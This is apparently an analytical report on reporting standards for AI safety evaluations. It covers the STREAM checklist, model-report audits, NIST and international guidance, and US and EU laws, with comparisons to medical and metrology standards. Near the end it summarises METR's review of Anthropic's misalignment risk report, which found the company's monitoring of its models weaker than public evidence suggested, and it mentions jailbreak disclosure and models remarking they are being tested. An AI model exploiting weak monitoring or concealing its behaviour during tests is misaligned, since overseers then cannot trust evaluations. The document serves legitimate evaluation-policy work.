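A method's label can also become outdated. Leprêtre (2026) reports that the Codex committee on methods asked its counterpart for spices and herbs whether a listed Type III method was still fit for purpose. The four types themselves last longer than the methods assigned to them. The summary of changes in Codex Alimentarius' *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* (2026) does not mention the types.

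According to CCSI, the default emission factors in the IPCC's tier system are based on data collected in the early 1990s from countries that were then OECD members, mostly rich economies, and they often differ significantly from countries' own factors. The guidelines also have more than one edition. IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a period when developing countries were supposed to use the 1996 guidelines but some had begun using the 2006 ones. "Tier 1" could then refer to different methods and factors, depending on the edition.

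Metrologists still disagree about basic terms. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes of the committee responsible for the VIM and the GUM, records that the committee's two working groups could not agree on whether to redefine measurement uncertainty as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". About 450 people gave their opinion at a webinar, and two-thirds were in favour, but half said they needed more justification. The draft of the next edition keeps the old definition. The committee is also amending the GUM because it is inconsistent in how it treats non-linear models that need higher-order terms. Attribution patching drops terms of this kind.

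AI judges will probably go out of date sooner than any of these standards, because vendors replace models within months. A version number and date identify the judge but don't let anyone rerun it after the vendor withdraws it. If evaluators keep the responses it scored, another judge can score them later.

### Whether reporting guidelines change practice

The best-studied guideline is CONSORT, the general checklist for randomised trials that CONSORT-Surrogate extends. A Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Most of the evaluations compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. The largest of these five differences was for treatment concealment, which 45% of trials in endorsing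 journals described adequately, compared with 22% in other journals.

These results don't prove that the checklist caused the improvement, because journals that endorse guidelines may also have more careful editors and authors. Few of the evaluations adjusted for such differences. Even in endorsing journals, more than half of trials did not describe concealment adequately.

Hair and colleagues (2019) got more discouraging results from a randomised experiment on 1,689 manuscripts about animal research submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. The journal asked one group of authors to submit a completed copy of ARRIVE, a reporting checklist for animal studies, and handled the other manuscripts as usual. No paper in either group complied fully. Compliance clearly improved on only one item, the description of how the animals were kept, where it rose from 52% to 74%. Asking for a checklist therefore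 did little when nobody checked the paper against it.

Convenient tools alone haven't been enough to standardise reporting either. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and concluded that tools for standardised scores, such as SacreBLEU, were still far from widely adopted. Many recent papers copied scores from earlier work without checking that they were comparable. The study period ended only two years after SacreBLEU appeared, so it offers little evidence about adoption since then.

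Metrology's standards are widely adopted, but there is little direct evidence of their benefit. According to JCGM's minutes, 454 international standards refer to the VIM and 747 refer to the GUM, and national laboratories use both documents daily without formally citing them. These figures show that people consult the documents, but not how often their published results include a proper uncertainty budget.

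Climate reporting adds outside review. According to UNFCCC's *Review Handbook*, teams of experts assess whether national inventories are consistent with the 2006 IPCC guidelines, which countries must use. Requiring countries to follow guidelines had not been enough to ensure consistency. CCSI found that the inventories in China's earlier biennial reports applied the IPCC guidelines only in part, with gaps in data continuity and no regular analysis of key categories.

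The software that runs an AI evaluation could fill in most of a tier statement, because it already has the number of items, the temperature, the output limit and the judge's version. Measuring the judge's error rates requires human labels, so evaluators are most likely to leave that field blank. If the software printed "judge not validated" whenever the field was empty, readers would at least know that the evaluators had reported no validation.

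## What current rules for AI evaluation reports require

If a developer uses a less demanding procedure in place of a better one and follows the most detailed reporting checklist, readers will usually learn about the substitution, at least for the tests the checklist covers. They usually won't learn about it from a developer that only complies with most of the laws, because those laws mainly require companies to publish a safety policy, not to describe how they measured anything.

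### STREAM's criteria for benchmark tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for *model reports*, the documents in which developers describe their safety tests of a new model (many companies call them model cards or system cards). The checklist draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers only benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

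STREAM has 28 criteria. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for meeting only its stated minimum. These are the criteria most likely to reveal a substitution:

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Number of questions the model answered | If these were a subset, the size of the original test and how the developer chose them |
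| Format and scoring | Format of the answers | Any departure from an outside designer's recommended method, with a reason |
| Automated judge | Name of the judge model | Any modifications to it |
| Judging process | Description of the instructions and of how the judge scores | An example prompt, whether the judge scored responses more than once, and how the developer combined the scores |
| Judge validation | Whether anyone compared the judge with human experts or another automated judge | The level of agreement, or the reason for not checking |
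| Model version | Whether the developer tested the version it released, and with which safeguards | If it tested only other versions, an estimate of the difference in capability |
| Elicitation (getting the model to show what it can do) | Prompting, sampling strategy, tools and supporting software | Temperature, limits on tokens or time, and more detail on the methods |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | Number of runs |

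A report with full credit on all eight criteria would reveal a shortened test, a low token limit or an unvalidated judge. The format and scoring criterion comes closest to prohibiting developers from reporting a simplified procedure under the name of the full one. However, it applies only when someone outside the company designed the test and recommended a method, so it doesn't cover a developer that simplifies the scoring of its own test.

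The minimum requirements are much weaker. A report can get half credit for elicitation without giving the temperature or the token limit, even though both settings greatly changed scores in earlier examples.

STREAM also counts a detail only if it appears in the model report itself, even when the paper that introduced the benchmark already gives it. Readers therefore don't have to search other documents to find out what the developer ran.

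As with the medical checklist for surrogate endpoints, a developer can satisfy the judge validation criterion by stating that nobody validated the judge and explaining why. If somebody did validate the judge, the developer only has to report a measure of agreement. McCaslin and colleagues' example of good reporting gives a rank correlation of about 0.8 between an automated judge and three experts on 192 responses. A judge that scored every response one point too high would still rank them perfectly, so the correlation does not show whether the judge's scores are too high. Readers would need the judge's error rates to correct the evaluation score.

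The uncertainty criterion has a similar gap. In another of STREAM's examples, an invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. If the standard deviation measures variation between runs, that variation explains almost the whole interval, since 1.96 × 8.2/√10 is about 5.1 points and the interval extends 5.2 points either way. The interval would then leave out the error from the choice of questions, which alone could give a margin of up to 14 points on a test of 48 questions, the number in a third example. McCaslin and colleagues let evaluators choose the uncertainty measure, so a report can get full credit without stating which kind of variation its interval covers.

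### Three model reports compared with STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published them between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time, so other companies may have reported less.

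Two analysts scored most of the evaluations independently, and one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three researchers, who had helped write STREAM, then settled disagreements and invited the companies to respond. Of the 23 criteria, eight were met in full by at least one evaluation, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any report.

Reporting on individual evaluations was much less complete than this combined record. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and eight of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risks. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any evaluation, and Google DeepMind's at most five of 19. The companies also omitted different information. For a virology test that appears in all three reports, Google DeepMind was the only company to give labelled confidence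 intervals and the only one to leave out human scores.

The most notable details missing from all three were example questions, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion about risk. The account of elicitation matters most for identifying the procedure, because it includes temperature and token limits. The counts show only what the companies published. Reed and colleagues suggest a company might leave out elicitation details because they could help attackers or have commercial value.

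Naming the procedure may not be enough, as the virology test shows. OpenAI stated that it had used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have reached its ceiling and hidden the improvement. OpenAI could not have said that it was departing from the recommended method, because SecureBio published its recommendation later. Readers could see which version OpenAI had used, but they needed results from the harder one to know that the tie was misleading.

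Reed and colleagues mix the two versions in one of their charts. They add human scores to Google DeepMind's results and conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat human experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on three others. On the virology test, the model took the easier version and the experts took the harder one. The caption discloses this, but if someone copies the chart without the caption, readers won't see that the comparison is unfair.

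Three reports from early 2025 can't show how companies report today. Reed and colleagues' overall impression was that reports were becoming more detailed.

### Guidance from NIST and the international network

The US government's main guidance on this subject is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The practices are voluntary. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. An international network of government institutes still linked to this draft in July.

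NIST has since turned to uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance compared with the tools they already have, such as an internet search. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a further draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published a preliminary list of agreed practices in February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the list as reflecting much of the US work. The network's fuller guide, *Best Practice*, followed in July. It builds on the NIST draft and is meant for third-party evaluators who run existing tests.

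Much of the guide's advice is about what evaluators should document, including the temperature, the company that served the model, the number of trials per question and any changes to the prompts. Evaluators could satisfy this with a private file that readers of the score might never see. The wording is stronger for some items, which evaluators should report rather than just document. These include the model's reasoning effort, a measure of uncertainty and any remarks by the model that it is being tested.

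The guide also warns that the rule for combining repeated attempts affects what a test measures, so evaluators should document both the metric and the rule. They should check automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample.

The guide leaves open whether a version of an evaluation that needs less computing counts as good practice, but some of its own advice creates one. As a rule of thumb, it recommends setting aside 70% to 80% of a benchmark for tuning prompts and using only the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score, so that evaluators don't tune on the questions they report. On a benchmark of 500 questions, that leaves 100 to 150. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error rises from 1.8 percentage points to between 3.3 and 4.0. Accepting more sampling error to remove a bias is often worthwhile, but the result is no longer a score on the full benchmark.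 The guide also calls for evaluators to document how they split the questions.

The guide does not cover automated refusal tests, attacks on safeguards or measurements of how a model tends to behave. It therefore gives evaluators no instructions for reporting a jailbreak success rate.

Other members of the network published shorter posts on related questions. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start with lightweight tests and to state the limitations clearly in any report, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In effect, this advice allows evaluators to use a surrogate as long as the report makes that clear to readers.

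*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), covers publication more directly and is not limited to automated tests. Its list of details to disclose includes the equation or code behind each metric, the prompt and version of any judge model, and how much people checked the judge's verdicts. The post also recommends giving enough context to show whether a result describes a single attempt or hundreds of differently worded ones. An evaluator who did all this would reveal almost every substitution found in jailbreak studies. But the post is only advice, and the ARRIVE experiment on animal research papers gives little reason to expect that advice alone will change what evaluators report.

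### Evaluation Cards and missing settings

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses software to assemble a record from benchmark documentation, databases of test results and information about models, rather than giving evaluators another checklist to fill in. A record can be incomplete, and the software flags what is missing.

The system replaces a benchmark name alone with a path of up to five levels. In one example, the path traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to a result on MATH-500 published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The path thus shows that the score came from only 500 of MATH's problems, which the original claim omitted.

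Another signal warns readers when settings needed to reproduce a result are missing. It mainly checks for the temperature, top-p (another sampling setting), the token limit, the prompt template and the reasoning setting. These settings would expose many of the gaps in tests that use cut-off or single responses. They do not include the judge's error rates, so a result could pass this check even if nobody had validated the judge.

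Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where both the developer and an outside party had reported a result, the outside parties' records had 16.6% of the relevant fields filled in and the developers' had 0.0%. For 98.2% of combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported anything.

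Results differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups where several organisations had reported the same metric. Undisclosed differences in procedure would produce such gaps, but so could sampling error and different model versions.

The figures describe a database built largely by automatic extraction and community contributions, so a field may be blank because the database missed a setting that the original document gave. The 96.5% measures how often a setting is missing from the database, and it overstates how often evaluators left one out if the extraction missed some. In either case, a reader comparing scores in a table doesn't have the setting.

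### What the law requires

A law can require a company to describe a particular measurement or to publish its safety framework, which is its general policy for testing models and responding to risks. Only a description of the measurement would reveal that the company had substituted an approximation for the intended test. For example, a company whose framework promises to test every new model for biological risks could keep that promise by asking 500 questions and having experts grade the answers, or by asking 50 and having another model grade them.

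The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most demanding rules on measurement. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the international network's guide, one of the code's appendices requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real use. A developer that ran a surrogate would need evidence that the surrogate was accurate enough to meet these standards. Reproducibility alone would not be enough, since a biased test at temperature zero is also reproducible.

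Under the code, however, developers send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office. They publish only a summary, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce a serious risk. The regulator might therefore learn about a substitution that other readers could not detect.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The statute does not explicitly require sample sizes, judges or settings, so a summary can comply without identifying the procedure used. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might break this rule if it knowingly reported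 a surrogate's result under the reference procedure's name, but the case against a company that merely left out its settings would be much weaker.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither duty requires developers to describe how they measured a risk.

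Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, with audits beginning in 2028. An auditor who examined the evaluation records could find a substitution that no public document mentions, but might miss it by checking only whether the company had done the tests its framework promised.

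### Reasons to withhold details

Some details are too dangerous to publish. A test of knowledge about biological weapons may include correct answers about how to make them, and attackers could follow a full account of a successful jailbreak. Published test questions can also leak into later models' training data, and Canada's post concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce this risk only by withholding a large proportion of the questions. Companies may also want to keep effective prompting methods from competitors.

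These are good reasons to withhold questions, answers and attack prompts, but they rarely apply to the details that identify a procedure. For example, the tier statement for the invented refusal test revealed no harmful requests. Elicitation is harder to report safely, since a detailed account of how a team got past a model's safeguards could help attackers. But a company can still publish the number of attempts and keep the prompts secret.

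ISED distinguishes three audiences. The general public should get enough information to understand a result without learning how to misuse the model. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. The model's developer may need the full details of any vulnerability to fix it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, has proposed disclosure tiers for biological safety evaluations. These tiers set who may see which information and are unrelated to approximation tiers. A company could publish its simplest surrogate in full and show its most careful test only to a government institute.

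### Inspection by outsiders

Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive information without losing credit if it shows that information to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes the third party's statement in the model report.

The statement reveals a substitution only if it describes what the developer ran. "The elicitation followed best practices" would not do this, whereas "The developer ran 50 of the 200 questions once each, and we checked the logs" would identify the approximation without disclosing any questions.

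The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping complete logs of the model's responses and the judge's verdicts, along with the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code. An inspector could use these records to re-score the responses with a better judge and measure how much the scores change.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that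 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Some of METR's evidence came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who have only the public version must take METR's word for what the examples show. Although this finding concerned safeguards, an inspector could also discover a substituted measurement by comparing the published account with the material behind it.

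Inspection is less useful for comparing companies. If METR confirmed that one developer had measured its refusal rate properly, readers still could not tell whether a rival's higher rate came from a safer model or an easier test. To find out, they would need both companies to publish tier statements.
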